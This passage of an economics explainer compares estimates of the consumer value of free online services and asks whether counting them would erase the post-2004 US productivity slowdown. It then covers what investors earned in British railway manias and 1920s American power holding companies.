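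The straight line is an assumption. Goolsbee and Klenow repeated the calculation with a demand curve on which σ stays the same however little people use the internet. The surplus is then

surplus = (1 − L)^(−1 ÷ (σ − 1)) − 1

less the small access fee.

| σ | Surplus with straight-line demand | Surplus with constant σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.9% of full income | 26.8% of full income |
| 1.6 | 2.3% | 12.5% |
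| 2 | 1.9% | 7.3% |

Both columns use the same survey. The figures on the right are larger because the constant-σ curve makes the first few minutes online each week enormously valuable. Nobody has seen what people would do if an hour online cost ten times as much, so the data can't be used to tell which curve is right. But if the first minutes were that valuable, nearly every household would have paid for a subscription, yet 37 per cent of the people in the survey were not online. Goolsbee and Klenow were wary of the constant-σ curve for this reason.

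Goolsbee and Klenow also tried the conventional method, which applies the same triangle to access fees instead of time. Earlier research had found that a 1 per cent rise in the fee reduced demand by 0.27 per cent for dial-up and 1.49 per cent for broadband. These estimates imply a surplus of only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent of income, or $50 to $290 a year. They distrusted this result because the fee was a small part of the cost of using the internet and varied little between households.

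### Adding television

Television competes with the internet for people's free time, so Brynjolfsson and Oh added it to the model as a separate activity in their 2012 conference paper, *The Attention Economy*. They also gave the first minute online a finite value, to avoid results like those for constant σ. They estimated that the internet was worth an average of $838 billion a year to Americans from 2007 to 2011, or 5.8 per cent of GDP, and that television was worth about 10 per cent of GDP.

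Brynjolfsson and Oh's conference paper puts the figure for 2011 alone at $1,196 billion. The Dish's *What Is The Internet Worth?* (2013) and Quartz's *Four ways to convince yourself the internet is making you richer* both quote their estimate for that year as $564 billion, or $2,600 per user. That is less than half the conference paper's figure, so it must come from another version of the work.

The yearly figures are erratic too. In the conference paper, the surplus rises from $676 billion in 2009 to $1,040 billion in 2010, although average leisure time online rose only from 5.5 to 5.6 hours a week. The published version, *The Attention Economy* (Brynjolfsson, Kim and Oh, 2023), puts the average increase between 2002 and 2011 at $38 billion a year, or about $340 billion over nine years, while the conference paper has an increase of $634 billion in the last four years alone.

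Brynjolfsson and Oh chose six parameters to match ten yearly figures for time online. With so few figures, many combinations of parameters can match almost perfectly but imply very different values for the hours online that nobody has had to give up. The $564 billion estimate is therefore much less precise than its three digits suggest.

### Paying people to stop

A more direct approach is to measure willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up a good for a stated time. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked a sample of American Facebook users whether they would rather keep Facebook or give it up for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person answered this question once, for a sum between $1 and $1,000. The share of people who refuse each sum gives a demand curve, and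 the median value is the sum that half would accept.

The researchers picked one in every 200 respondents and carried out that person's choice, paying the money after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. This gave respondents a reason to answer honestly. Suppose Anna would need at least $40 to give up Facebook for a month. If she refuses an offer of $50, she may miss a deal she would have liked. If she accepts $30, she may have to give up Facebook for less than it is worth to her.

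The median was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The margins of error, about $32 to $72 and $27 to $52, overlap, so it is unclear whether the value really fell. Heavier users wanted more money, and people who also used Instagram or YouTube wanted less.

In a laboratory experiment in Europe, students wanted a median of €536 to give up the messaging service WhatsApp for a month, €97 for Facebook and €59 for maps on their phones. The median was less than €7 for Instagram and zero for Twitter. The students said they valued WhatsApp so highly because they used it to arrange their lives with family, friends and classmates.

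Real payments are expensive, so the researchers also collected about 65,000 answers to hypothetical questions in online surveys in 2016 and 2017. The questions were about giving up a whole category of service for a year.

| Category | Median value of a year's use, 2017 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 | $13,947 to $22,080 |
| Email | $8,414 | $6,886 to $10,218 |
| Maps | $3,648 | $2,687 to $5,051 |
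| Video | $1,173 | $940 to $1,490 |
| Online shopping | $842 | $700 to $1,020 |
| Social media | $322 | $240 to $432 |
| Music | $168 | $129 to $217 |
| Messaging | $155 | $114 to $210 |

Some of these estimates are believable. The value of online shopping is similar to the gain of about $1,150 per household that Dolfen and colleagues calculated from card payments, without a survey. The three largest are harder to trust. Many people can't do their jobs without search and email, so their answers may include part of their wages. Because no money changed hands, careless answers also had no consequences for the people who gave them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest relying more on changes from year to year than on levels, since a bias that is the same every year cancels out.

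### Ten services in thirteen countries

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Digital Welfare of Nations*. They surveyed 39,717 Facebook users in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month, and each choice had a 2 per cent chance of being carried out. Eighty-one per cent of those offered $5 refused, as did 24 per cent of those offered $100. The median value users placed on a month of Facebook was $31, with country medians ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

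The researchers made real offers only for Facebook. They valued nine other services (Google Search, Google Maps, YouTube, WhatsApp, Instagram, Amazon, TikTok, Twitter and Snapchat) with a ranking exercise. People saw three options at a time, such as a month without YouTube, a month without meeting friends in person or the loss of a sum of money, and picked the best and the worst. People valued Google Search most, above meeting friends.

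They multiplied each country's median monthly valuation of Facebook by the number of users there and by twelve, then added up the results. The total was $246 billion a year, though the paper gives $284 billion elsewhere. They then used the ranking to extend this estimate to the other services. The total for all ten was $2.52 trillion a year, or 5.95 per cent of the countries' combined GDP. The United States accounted for $1.29 trillion of that total.

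About nine tenths of the total therefore comes from the ranking. A ranking can show that people would miss Google Search more than Facebook, but to put a dollar figure on the difference, the researchers had to assume that money values are proportional to the strength of preference in the ranking. The $2.52 trillion deserves much less confidence than the $31 for Facebook, which comes from real offers to nearly 40,000 people.

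The real offers had problems too. The researchers selected 379 people to leave Facebook, but only 170 tried, and 113 succeeded and received their money. Closing an account took at least eight clicks, and some people may have missed the email asking them to do it. Five of the eight researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the project, and the two who led it from outside had received gifts from Meta. Meta had no veto over what they published, according to ScienceBlog. The survey ran on Facebook, which gave the researchers an unusually good sample of its users but no information about people who don't use it.

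In the study, people in poor neighbourhoods valued Facebook about as much as people in rich ones did, so it was worth a larger share of poorer people's income. The ten services were also worth more, relative to income, in poorer countries. This pattern across countries is strong when they are weighted by their number of Facebook users and weaker when they are weighted equally. Online shopping, by contrast, benefited richer households more.

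### Is an hour of leisure worth an hour's pay?

Most employees can't work an extra paid hour whenever they like, so their leisure may be worth less than their wage. *What Are We Not Doing When We Are Online?* (Wallsten, 2015) examined what Americans gave up to be online, using official time diaries from about 124,000 people between 2003 and 2011. Each minute of leisure on a computer was associated with only 0.27 fewer minutes of paid work, along with 0.29 fewer minutes of other leisure (about half of it television) and 0.12 fewer minutes of sleep. The rest came from travel, housework, study and other activities. These are correlations, and the computer leisure category leaves out email, games and online video.

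Goolsbee and Klenow answered part of this by pointing out that if everyone values leisure at the same fraction of their wage, the estimate of σ doesn't change and the surplus shrinks in proportion. At half the wage, a surplus of $2,500 to $3,800 becomes $1,250 to $1,900, still far more than the estimate from access fees. Choice experiments avoid the problem entirely because they don't use wages.

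The 13-country study suggests a deeper problem with counting hours, because the value people get from a site doesn't rise in proportion to the time they spend on it. The third of users who spent the most time on Facebook used it for nearly 13 times as long as the third who spent the least, but valued it only about twice as much ($40.61 a month against $19.72). Time is an even worse guide when comparing different services. Brynjolfsson and Oh divided the value of free sites among them according to time spent, which gave Facebook about 18 times as much as Wikipedia, even though someone who finds the right article in two minutes may gain more than someone who scrolls for an hour.

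### What did people do before?

Wallsten argues that the time-based estimates are almost certainly too high, mainly because time online displaces other activities. An hour reading a newspaper on a screen isn't obviously worth more than an hour reading the paper edition. Displacement also complicates the figures for online sales. In the 1960s, the economic historian Robert Fogel made the same point about American railways. He argued that their contribution was only their advantage over existing ways of moving goods, such as ships on waterways, and that this was much smaller than most people had believed.

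This criticism is only partly fair, because the models already subtract the value of the time people spend online. But if people would happily return to television as soon as the internet became slightly more troublesome, the true σ is higher than Goolsbee and Klenow estimated from wages, and the surplus is lower. They acknowledged this and compared internet use in areas with cheap and expensive cable television. They found no difference, which suggests that television and the internet weren't very close substitutes in 2005. Brynjolfsson and Oh estimated that people switched between the internet and television only a little more readily than between the internet and other goods.

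In choice experiments, respondents make this calculation themselves. Someone who would be just as happy with a newspaper will give up online news for very little money. But the older alternatives may have become harder to find or use. A driver who gave up digital maps today would find fewer paper maps on sale than in 1995 and would have less practice reading them. The experiments measure what people would lose if a service disappeared now. That can be more than they gained when it arrived, as with the Kashmir pharmacies that could no longer manage without the internet.

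### Why the values can't be added up

The eight values in the 2019 table sum to just over $32,000. The Internet Association, an industry group, presented that sum in *IA releases new economic data showing billions of dollars in value* as what the average person gains from free services. Across about 250 million American adults, it would come to $8 trillion a year, around 40 per cent of GDP at the time.

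Suppose Anna earns $40,000 a year in a job that requires both email and a search engine. She might want close to $40,000 to give up either one for a year, because she would lose the job without it. The two values add up to $80,000, but if she gave up both services she would still lose only one job. Adding the values of separate services can also give too low a total. If she has two equally good map apps, she would give up either for almost nothing, but would want far more to give up both.

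A separate part of the 2019 study shows how large the error can be. People ranked losses, such as a year without search engines, against cuts in pay. They ranked a year without any internet as worse than earning $1,000 less, but not as bad as earning $5,000 less. If the whole internet is worth less than $5,000 a year to a typical person, its parts can't together be worth $32,000.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the sum is plausible because it is close to an independent estimate based on the prices of phones and computers and the amount of data people use. But two methods can agree by accident, and the pay-cut ranking comes closer to measuring what people would lose if everything went at once. The 13-country total adds up ten services in the same way. Six of them are social or messaging apps, which partly replace each other, so the direction of that total's error is unclear.

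### Being paid and paying

The pay-cut ranking puts the value of a year of search below $1,000. The same team's survey, which offered compensation, put it at $17,530, more than 17 times as much. The ranking is closer to asking what people would pay.

People usually want more money to part with something than they would pay to get it. Income explains some of this, since someone who earns $30,000 can't pay $17,530 for a search engine but can refuse to give it up for less. Habit also matters, because people who have never paid for a website may resent being asked what they would pay and answer zero.

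Estimates of what people would pay for the internet are much lower. In a survey that Wallsten describes, the economists Rosston, Savage and Waldman found in 2010 that households would pay about $80 a month for fast and reliable broadband. They paid about $40, which leaves a surplus of roughly $480 a year for the connection that home users need to reach any search engine.

The usual argument is that people already have these services, so economists should ask how much money would make up for losing them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) take this position in *What is Generative AI Worth?* This approach is reasonable for estimating how much harm a shutdown would do. It is less suitable for comparing free services with ordinary goods in GDP, because GDP counts bread at what people paid for it, not at what they would demand to go without it.

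The choice of average matters almost as much. In that study of AI chatbots, which estimated a total of $172 billion a year for the United States, users wanted a mean of $124.50 a month to give up access and a median of $11.48. A few people who refuse every offer can account for most of the mean. They have little effect on the median, but multiplying the median by the number of users, as in the 13-country study, doesn't give a true total either.

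### Platforms that users would rather not have

All of these methods assume that if people want money to give up a service, they are better off because it exists. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with American college students, using TikTok and Instagram. It asked students how much they would want to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed, and then how much they would want if everyone left.

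According to a summary of the 2023 version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 and $10 respectively for everyone to leave, themselves included. The standard method would record a surplus of $59 from TikTok, even though the typical user would pay to abolish it. A student who leaves alone misses the jokes, plans and gossip that friends share there, but would not if everyone left, so much of the $59 is compensation for being left out. By this measure, 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users were worse off because the platforms existed. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, an article about a later version, gives 60 and 46 per cent.

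The defence in the 13-country study is that GDP has the same flaw, because it also counts things that people buy out of habit or by mistake and ignores the harm that one person's purchase does to others. That is true, but it doesn't make the surplus figures for social media more reliable. A better defence is that choice experiments can include such effects if researchers change the question, as Bursztyn and colleagues did.

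The result may not extend far beyond students and these two platforms. Search, email and maps make up over 90 per cent of the 2019 values, and few people would be likely to pay to abolish maps. Email is less certain, since many people use it mainly because everyone else does. This effect can also make a harmless service look more valuable than it is. The students who wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp would have lost contact with their friends, but they would have lost very little if they had all moved to another app together.

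### Why the estimates differ so much

The table lists the main estimates, all for the United States except the last. Where a source gives a share of income or a monthly amount, the yearly figure is a conversion.

| Method | Source | Year of data | What it values | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access fees | Goolsbee and Klenow | 2005 | Leisure use of the internet | $50 to $290 per user |
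| Time, straight-line demand | Goolsbee and Klenow | 2005 | Leisure use of the internet | $2,500 to $3,800 per user |
| Time, constant σ | Goolsbee and Klenow | 2005 | Leisure use of the internet | About $9,600 to $35,000 per user |
| Time, with television | Brynjolfsson and Oh | 2011 | Leisure use of the internet | $564 billion or $1,196 billion, depending on the version |
| Willingness to pay | Rosston and colleagues | 2010 | Fast home broadband | About $480 per household |
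| Willingness to accept, real offers | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2016 and 2017 | Facebook | About $450 to $580 per user |
| Willingness to accept, hypothetical | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2017 | All search engines | $17,530 per person |
| Ranking, scaled by real offers | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Published 2023 | Ten services in 13 countries | $2.52 trillion |

Most of the spread comes from differences in method rather than real differences between users or years. Goolsbee and Klenow's three rows describe the same people in the same year. Counting the time these people spend online instead of the fees they pay multiplies the result by at least eight, and replacing the straight-line demand curve with constant σ multiplies it again by four to nine. For search, asking people what they would accept to give it up produced a figure at least 17 times as high as asking what they would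 pay to keep it.

The rows also cover different things. Time-based estimates leave out everything people do online at work, while people who name a price for giving up search for a year are probably counting their use of it at work too. Estimates from access fees are the most likely to be too low, because they leave out the time people spend online, which is worth more than the fees. The hypothetical figures for search and email are the most likely to be too high, because they are inconsistent with the same team's ranking.

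The middle estimates agree somewhat better. Goolsbee and Klenow's straight-line estimate is still over $1,000 per user if leisure is worth only half the wage. In the pay-cut ranking, a year of internet is worth $1,000 to $5,000. The $564 billion was a little under 4 per cent of GDP, and Quartz cites a sceptic of such estimates who still arrived at 2 to 4 per cent. A gain of a few thousand dollars per user is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence for the United States in the 2000s and 2010s, though half or twice that amount would be hard to rule out.

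## Would counting free online services remove the productivity slowdown?

Counting free online services would remove only a small part of the slowdown. American labour productivity grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly after 2004 than in the decade before. Estimates that follow the rules of GDP reduce that gap by about 0.2 points at most. Larger estimates mostly measure how much people value free services today, but the effect on the slowdown depends on how much faster that value grew after 2004 than before.

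According to the mismeasurement hypothesis, productivity growth only appeared to slow after 2004. On this view, the gains moved into services such as search, maps and social networks, which GDP leaves out because users don't pay for them. In a related version, the error is in the price indexes. If statisticians miss improvements in quality, they overstate inflation and understate growth.

### What the hypothesis needs

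Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much output would have to be missing from the official statistics for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown. Productivity growth in the US nonfarm business sector was 0.38 percentage points a quarter lower from 2005 to 2015 than from 1995 to 2004, which compounds to a gap of 17.8 per cent over 43 quarters. Because this sector produces only about 75 per cent of GDP, Syverson used a lower figure for the whole economy. That gives a gap of 15 per cent, or $2.7 trillion in 2015, which is $8,400 per American.

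The version of Syverson's paper published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2017) starts from $3 trillion in lost output. By 2018 Syverson was citing $4 trillion, according to Marginal Revolution's *Syverson on Productivity* (2018). The loss grows for as long as productivity stays on the slower path.

Counting free online services would remove the slowdown only if official figures understated annual growth by 1.5 points more after 2004 than before. Even if Americans got $8,400 each from free services in 2015, that would not be enough to show this. GDP has never included consumer surplus, the value people get from goods beyond what they pay, and people in 2004 also got a surplus from many goods. Suppose official figures understated growth by 1 point a year in both periods. True growth would be 3.8 per cent before 2004 and 2.3 per cent after, instead of 2.8 and 1.3, and the slowdown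 would still be 1.5 points.

Official statistics missed a lot even before free online services appeared. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, point out that video recorders and mobile phones entered the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had fallen by some 80 per cent. Martin Baily, commenting on the paper, adds the example of television. Advertisers paid for American television, as they now pay for search engines, so GDP left out the programmes, while countries that charged viewers a licence fee counted them.

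In another comment on the paper, Robert Gordon looks at growth in total factor productivity since 1947. It slowed after 1973, sped up in 1995 and slowed again in 2004, by roughly 1.5 percentage points each time. If measurement error explained these changes, measurement would have had to get much worse, then much better, then much worse again, even though statisticians' methods stayed fairly constant.

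### Syverson's four tests

If free digital services were hiding growth, the countries that use them most should have the deepest slowdowns. Across 30 rich countries, annual labour productivity growth fell by an average of 1.2 percentage points after 2004. Syverson found no link between the size of a country's slowdown and the share of its households with broadband. The size of the slowdown also had no clear link to the share of the economy made up by computing and communications industries, especially when Ireland, an outlier, was excluded. These comparisons are imprecise because they use only about 25 countries. The margin of error allows for a slowdown nearly 0.2 percentage points deeper for every 10-point increase in the share of households with broadband.

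Syverson then gathered other economists' estimates of the internet's value to its users and scaled them up to 2015. Four studies based on demand for broadband gave between $17 billion and $132 billion. The reasoning is that people need a connection to use the free services, so what they would pay for it should include much of what the services are worth to them. Syverson adds that sellers of phones and connections can charge more when the free services improve, which brings some of their value into GDP.

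The largest estimate used Goolsbee and Klenow's method of valuing time. Syverson counted 10.8 hours of leisure a day for everyone and valued them at the average after-tax wage of $21.90. Adding ordinary income gave a full income of $128,400 a person. Goolsbee and Klenow's highest straight-line estimate of the surplus was about 3 per cent of full income, or $3,850. Syverson applied this to people with broadband at home and subtracted the same calculation for 2004, which left an increase of $842 billion, less than a third of $2.7 trillion.

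The $842 billion figure depends on the straight-line demand curve. With the constant-σ curve, which Goolsbee and Klenow distrusted, the same steps would give $2 trillion to $7.5 trillion, so the test is only as reliable as their reasons for distrusting that curve.

Another test is whether the industries that make the technology could have produced the missing $2.7 trillion. Syverson took a broad group of them, made up of computer and electronics makers, computer services, and the whole information sector, which includes publishing, film and telephone companies. Their value added grew by $545 billion after inflation between 2004 and 2015. If they had also produced the missing output, their growth would have been six times as large, and their output per worker would have risen by 363 per cent in eleven years. By comparison, output per worker rose by 83 per cent among makers of durable goods,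 the fastest-improving major sector of the 1995–2004 boom.

The sixfold figure is compatible with the hypothesis, which holds that these industries give away far more than they sell. But they made up only 7.7 per cent of GDP in 2004, and the missing output is about twice that share of GDP in 2015. It is hard to see why they would start producing so much more unmeasured value just when their measured growth slowed.

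The last test compares a country's total income with its total output, which should be equal. Statisticians calculate the two from different data, so they never match exactly. After 2004, American income exceeded output by an average of 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, and some people took this as a sign that firms were paying workers to make products that the firms then gave away. However, income had exceeded output since 1998, when productivity was growing fast. The extra income after 2004 also went to profits, while labour's share of income fell by 2.2 percentage points between 2004 and 2014.

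This is the weakest of the four tests because the gap would not be good evidence for the hypothesis anyway. When a company pays an engineer to work on a free service, its profit falls by the amount of the salary, so total income doesn't change.

### Correcting the known errors

Byrne and colleagues instead corrected the statistics one error at a time. The table shows how each correction changes labour productivity growth in American business. The last row is the sum of the others.

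| Percentage points a year | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Published growth | 3.26 | 1.44 |
| Better prices for computers, software and other equipment, and more intangible investment | +0.49 | +0.18 |
| Faster internet connections | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Wider choice from online shopping | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Switch to cheaper foreign suppliers | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| New methods of extracting oil and gas | 0 | +0.05 |
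| **Corrected growth** | **3.68** | **1.73** |

Correcting for measurement errors increases the slowdown from the published 1.82 points to 1.95. Official prices for computers and communication equipment were, if anything, less accurate after 2004, but the errors mattered less because American production of this equipment fell from 2.9 per cent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 per cent in 2014.

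The slowdown was also clear in industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, such as manufacturing, wholesale and retail. Leaving free search and social networks out of output statistics can't explain why a factory's recorded output per hour grew more slowly.

Free services themselves contribute nothing to the figures in the table. Byrne and colleagues regard them mostly as something people produce for themselves, using a phone, an internet connection and their own time. They compare this to a parent playing football with the children, where GDP includes the ball but not the game, however much the family enjoys it.

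Baily had expected free services and badly measured computer prices to explain a significant part of the slowdown, but says the paper changed his mind. He still thinks measurement is poor elsewhere, most of all in health care, where the statistics miss much of the improvement in treatment.

### Free content as barter

Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, found a way to include free services in GDP without estimating consumer surplus. They treat free content as barter, in which users give their attention and personal data in exchange for the content.

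Suppose a video site earns $10 by showing Anna adverts and spends it on making videos. At present GDP counts the advertising as a cost of selling other goods, and the videos don't appear. In the barter accounts, Anna supplies $10 of advert-watching and receives $10 of videos. Consumer spending rises by $10, and so does her income, as payment in kind. If someone uses the videos for work, they count as an input to another product, and GDP doesn't directly change.

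The videos count for $10 because they cost $10 to make, regardless of what Anna would have paid for them. GDP values government services, which also have no market price, in a similar way.

The barter can also raise productivity. If the cost of making videos halves, $10 pays for twice as many videos, and Anna still watches the same number of adverts. The site's real output doubles, but the attention it uses stays the same.

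Nakamura and colleagues valued all this content at $1,489 billion in 2025. Content paid for by advertising, such as search and television, was worth $538 billion. The other $951 billion was content that firms provide as marketing, including company websites and the free versions of AI chatbots. Before adding any of it to GDP, they subtracted the share that businesses use and costs such as advertising sales staff.

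Including free content adds 0.04 percentage points a year to real GDP growth from 1929 to 1995, 0.09 points from 1995 to 2022 and 0.22 points from 2022 to 2025. The researchers think the internet probably caused the increase after 1995 and AI the increase after 2022. Before 1995, counting free content slightly lowers total factor productivity growth in private business. People watched far more television by 1995 than in the 1940s, so the attention they gave in exchange for free content grew faster than the content they received.

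Counting free online services would shrink the measured slowdown only if it added more to growth after the slowdown began than before. The correction adds 0.04 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth for 2001–2007 and 0.07 points for 2010–2016, a difference of 0.03 points against a slowdown of about 1.2 points. The correction is larger for 2015–2025, at 0.15 points a year, but even if the official figures had missed nothing before 2004, that would offset only about an eighth of the slowdown.

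Counting free online services has only a small effect on productivity growth because growth accounting weights each product by its cost. Free digital content made up only about 3 per cent of the economy in 2025, although Americans spent nearly a third of their time online. Weighting it by the time people spend on it would make productivity growth much higher, but would mix two incompatible ways of valuing things.

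The 0.15 points also depend on assumptions about prices. Free content raises GDP growth before adjusting for inflation by only 0.03 points a year over 2015–2025, so about four fifths of the gain in real growth comes from falling prices. For AI content, the assumed fall is 41 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Nakamura and colleagues based half of the price index behind this figure on cloud computing prices and half on the growth of AI training datasets, which double in size about every eight months. Doubling the training data doesn't make an answer twice as good, so the 0.22 figure for the latest years is the least reliable of the three.

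The barter accounts leave out what amateurs post online, because GDP excludes unpaid work at home. Nakamura and colleagues estimated the value of this content separately, at $407 billion in 2025. They estimate that Americans spent 76 billion hours producing it in 2016. That time is worth $2.5 trillion at a programmer's pay, but only $113 billion if each hour is valued at the programming that television viewers receive for watching an hour of adverts.

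### A second figure beside GDP

Other economists want to measure what free services are worth to the people who use them. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson (2025) proposes a statistic that adds the benefits (the B) of free goods to ordinary income. His team values each free good by users' willingness to accept money to give it up, as in the Facebook experiments. GDP-B growth is the growth of this total, adjusted for inflation.

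Digital photography, like Anna's free phone map, made people better off while lowering GDP. People took about 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021. Over that period, the cost per photo fell from around 50 cents to nothing, and sales of film and cameras collapsed.

By this method, Facebook added 0.05 percentage points a year to American growth from 2003 to 2017, so it would take about 30 new services as valuable as Facebook to make up for a slowdown of 1.5 points. Preliminary estimates from a newer survey of about 33,000 people are much larger. The surplus from 24 categories of digital goods came to $900 a month, or $10,800 a year, which is more than the $8,400 that Syverson was looking for.

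That figure can't settle the question either. It covers paid services such as Netflix as well as free ones, and it doesn't account for one category replacing another, such as social media replacing news sites. It is also a total for 2024 and 2025, whereas testing the hypothesis requires comparing the increase since 2004 with the increase in the years before. Nobody ran these surveys in the 1990s.

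Brynjolfsson's team has tried to fill such gaps by having a language model answer as Facebook users of past years would. The model's median valuations for 2016 to 2024 were not significantly different from those of 12,000 real people. There are no real answers from earlier decades to check the model against.

Byrne and colleagues want to keep free services out of productivity figures. Many questions about growth, such as how much tax a government can expect to collect, concern the market economy, and a free map brings in no tax. Including the value of free time would also make the figures depend more on economists' models. Work has moved between homes and markets before, as when families by the middle of the twentieth century did for themselves the jobs that households had paid servants to do early in the century.

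Sichel also sees GDP as a measure of production, and suggests publishing it with a satellite account of economic welfare, a set of official tables that supplements GDP without changing it. Baily would like a satellite account for free services if the statistical agencies had the money. Brynjolfsson describes GDP-B as part of a dashboard of measures, so the two sides disagree less than it may appear.

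A measure of welfare that includes free online services might still show a slowdown. Byrne and colleagues used one of Brynjolfsson and Oh's estimates, that the value of these services rose by about $25 billion a year from 2002 to 2011. This would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, while business productivity growth slowed by about 1.8 points.

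## What did investors in railways, power companies and fibre networks earn?

A typical American user may gain a few thousand dollars a year from the internet, but many investors in its networks lost their money. Investors in railways and electric power had similar experiences. Those who bought near the height of a build-out mostly did badly, while those who bought much earlier or after the crash often did well.

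Investors can make money even when share prices fall, because they also collect dividends. Suppose Anna buys a railway share for £100, collects a £5 dividend every year for eight years, and then sells for £75. The price has fallen by a quarter, but she has received £115 in total. Total return counts the dividends as well as the price. Economic historians have calculated it for some booms, but for others only share prices are easy to find.

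### British railways in the 1840s

By the early 1840s, Britain's first railways were paying their owners well. The Liverpool and Manchester, which opened in 1830, had paid 9 to 10 per cent a year since 1835. Investors in the next wave hoped for about 10 per cent when government bonds paid 3 (Odlyzko 2012, *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*). They put about £180 million into railways between the end of 1843 and the end of 1853, roughly a third of what Britain produced in a year. Almost all of it came from individuals, among them Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Spending peaked at £44 million in 1847, when the whole national budget was about £50 million (Odlyzko 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*).

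Share prices had peaked two years earlier, in August 1845. Spending continued because investors bought shares in new railways by instalments, paying a deposit of about 10 per cent and the rest when the builders needed it. Suppose Anna has paid £2 towards a £20 share. If a fully paid share rises to £22, hers doubles to £4. If a fully paid share falls to £18, hers is worth nothing, and she may still owe the remaining £18.

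An index of railway shares fell 66 per cent, from a peak of 1,984 to 673 in April 1850 (Campbell and Turner, 2012, *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*). To find out what shareholders earned, Campbell (2012, *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*) followed the railways already running in January 1843 and compared them with 22 other large companies, such as banks, insurers and docks.

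| January 1843 = 1,000 | Established railways | Other large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices, August 1845 | 1,717 | 1,158 |
| Share prices, end of 1850 | 734 | 1,126 |
| Total return, end of 1850 | 1,067 | 1,566 |

Investors who held railway shares for all eight years earned less than 1 per cent a year, including dividends, compared with almost 6 per cent a year on shares in the other companies. Those who bought at the peak and held until the end of 1850 lost about 44 per cent. Odlyzko cites an estimate that dividends on ordinary railway shares averaged about 2.8 per cent from 1849 to 1858, which was less than government bonds had paid during the boom.

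The British public used the new lines heavily. The country had 2,057 miles of track in 1843 and 6,123 in 1850, and the network eventually reached about 20,000 miles. But on the ten largest railways, receipts rose by 44 per cent between 1847 and 1850 while the length of track rose by 110 per cent, so receipts per mile fell by almost a third. In 1855 the *Economist* called the railways an honour to the country but "great failures" commercially.

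Using lists of investors that Parliament had printed, Campbell and Turner found that women and clergymen put up only 1.2 per cent of the capital for new railway lines, while merchants put up 31 per cent. This does not fit the common belief that the losers were widows and clergymen tricked by promoters. The biggest gains went to people who subscribed before a company's shares began trading, because the price often jumped on the first day.

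The shareholder records of the Great Western Railway also show who bought and sold at the right time. Investors who held its shares in February 1843 and had sold them by February 1848 almost certainly made money. Those who bought later and still held their shares in February 1848 almost certainly lost money, and this second group was much larger. Women and inexperienced investors were more likely to be among the losers, and merchants among the winners. However, experienced investors supplied most of the money, and their returns from the industry as a whole were still disappointing.

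### A boom that paid, and others that didn't

Britain had four great investment booms between the 1820s and the 1860s, and one of them rewarded its investors.

| Boom | Money invested | Result for investors |
|---|---|---|
| 1820s, foreign loans and companies, mostly Latin American | £43 million | Almost a complete loss, as people saw it in the 1840s |
| 1830s, railways | £70 million | More than government bonds paid |
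| 1840s, railways | £180 million | Dividends of about 2.8 per cent |
| 1860s, railways | £180 million | Ruin for many |

Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, presents the railway mania of the 1830s as a counterexample to the idea that every mania ends badly. Share prices collapsed soon after the early excitement, but companies kept building, the lines attracted customers, and by 1843–44 people who had invested in the mid-1830s had made substantial gains. Those gains encouraged investors to expect the same from the much larger boom of the 1840s.

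American railways relied more on lenders. The network grew from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and bonds paid for more than three quarters of the construction boom, according to Fortune (2026). A company can skip a dividend in a bad year, but it must pay interest or default. Many railways went bankrupt whenever revenue dipped, so bondholders were at risk as well as shareholders. Construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896.

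### American power companies in the 1920s

American power companies also borrowed heavily in the 1920s, and many belonged to holding companies, which exist mainly to own shares in other companies. Shares in a holding company were riskier than the business of selling electricity, because it often owned other holding companies and each layer had its own debts. *Bubbles and Breakthroughs* (2026), a paper by the wealth manager HB Wealth, lists the decade's electricity boom alongside the canal, railway and dot-com manias.

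In a made-up example, a local power company has $100 million of equipment. It funded $80 million of this by selling bonds and preferred shares that pay a fixed 5 per cent, and $20 million by selling ordinary shares. Lower Holdings buys all the ordinary shares and borrows half the price at 5 per cent. Upper Holdings then buys all the shares of Lower Holdings for $10 million, again borrowing half the price. The shareholders of Upper Holdings now control $100 million of equipment with $5 million of their own money.

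| $ million a year | Good year | Weaker year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local company's profit before fixed payments | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| Left after the local company's payments | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Left after Lower Holdings' interest | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Left after Upper Holdings' interest | 1.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In the good year, Upper Holdings' shareholders earn 25 per cent on their money. When the local company's profit falls by a sixth, they earn 5 per cent. When it falls by a quarter, Upper Holdings can't pay its own lenders, although the local company still meets all its obligations.

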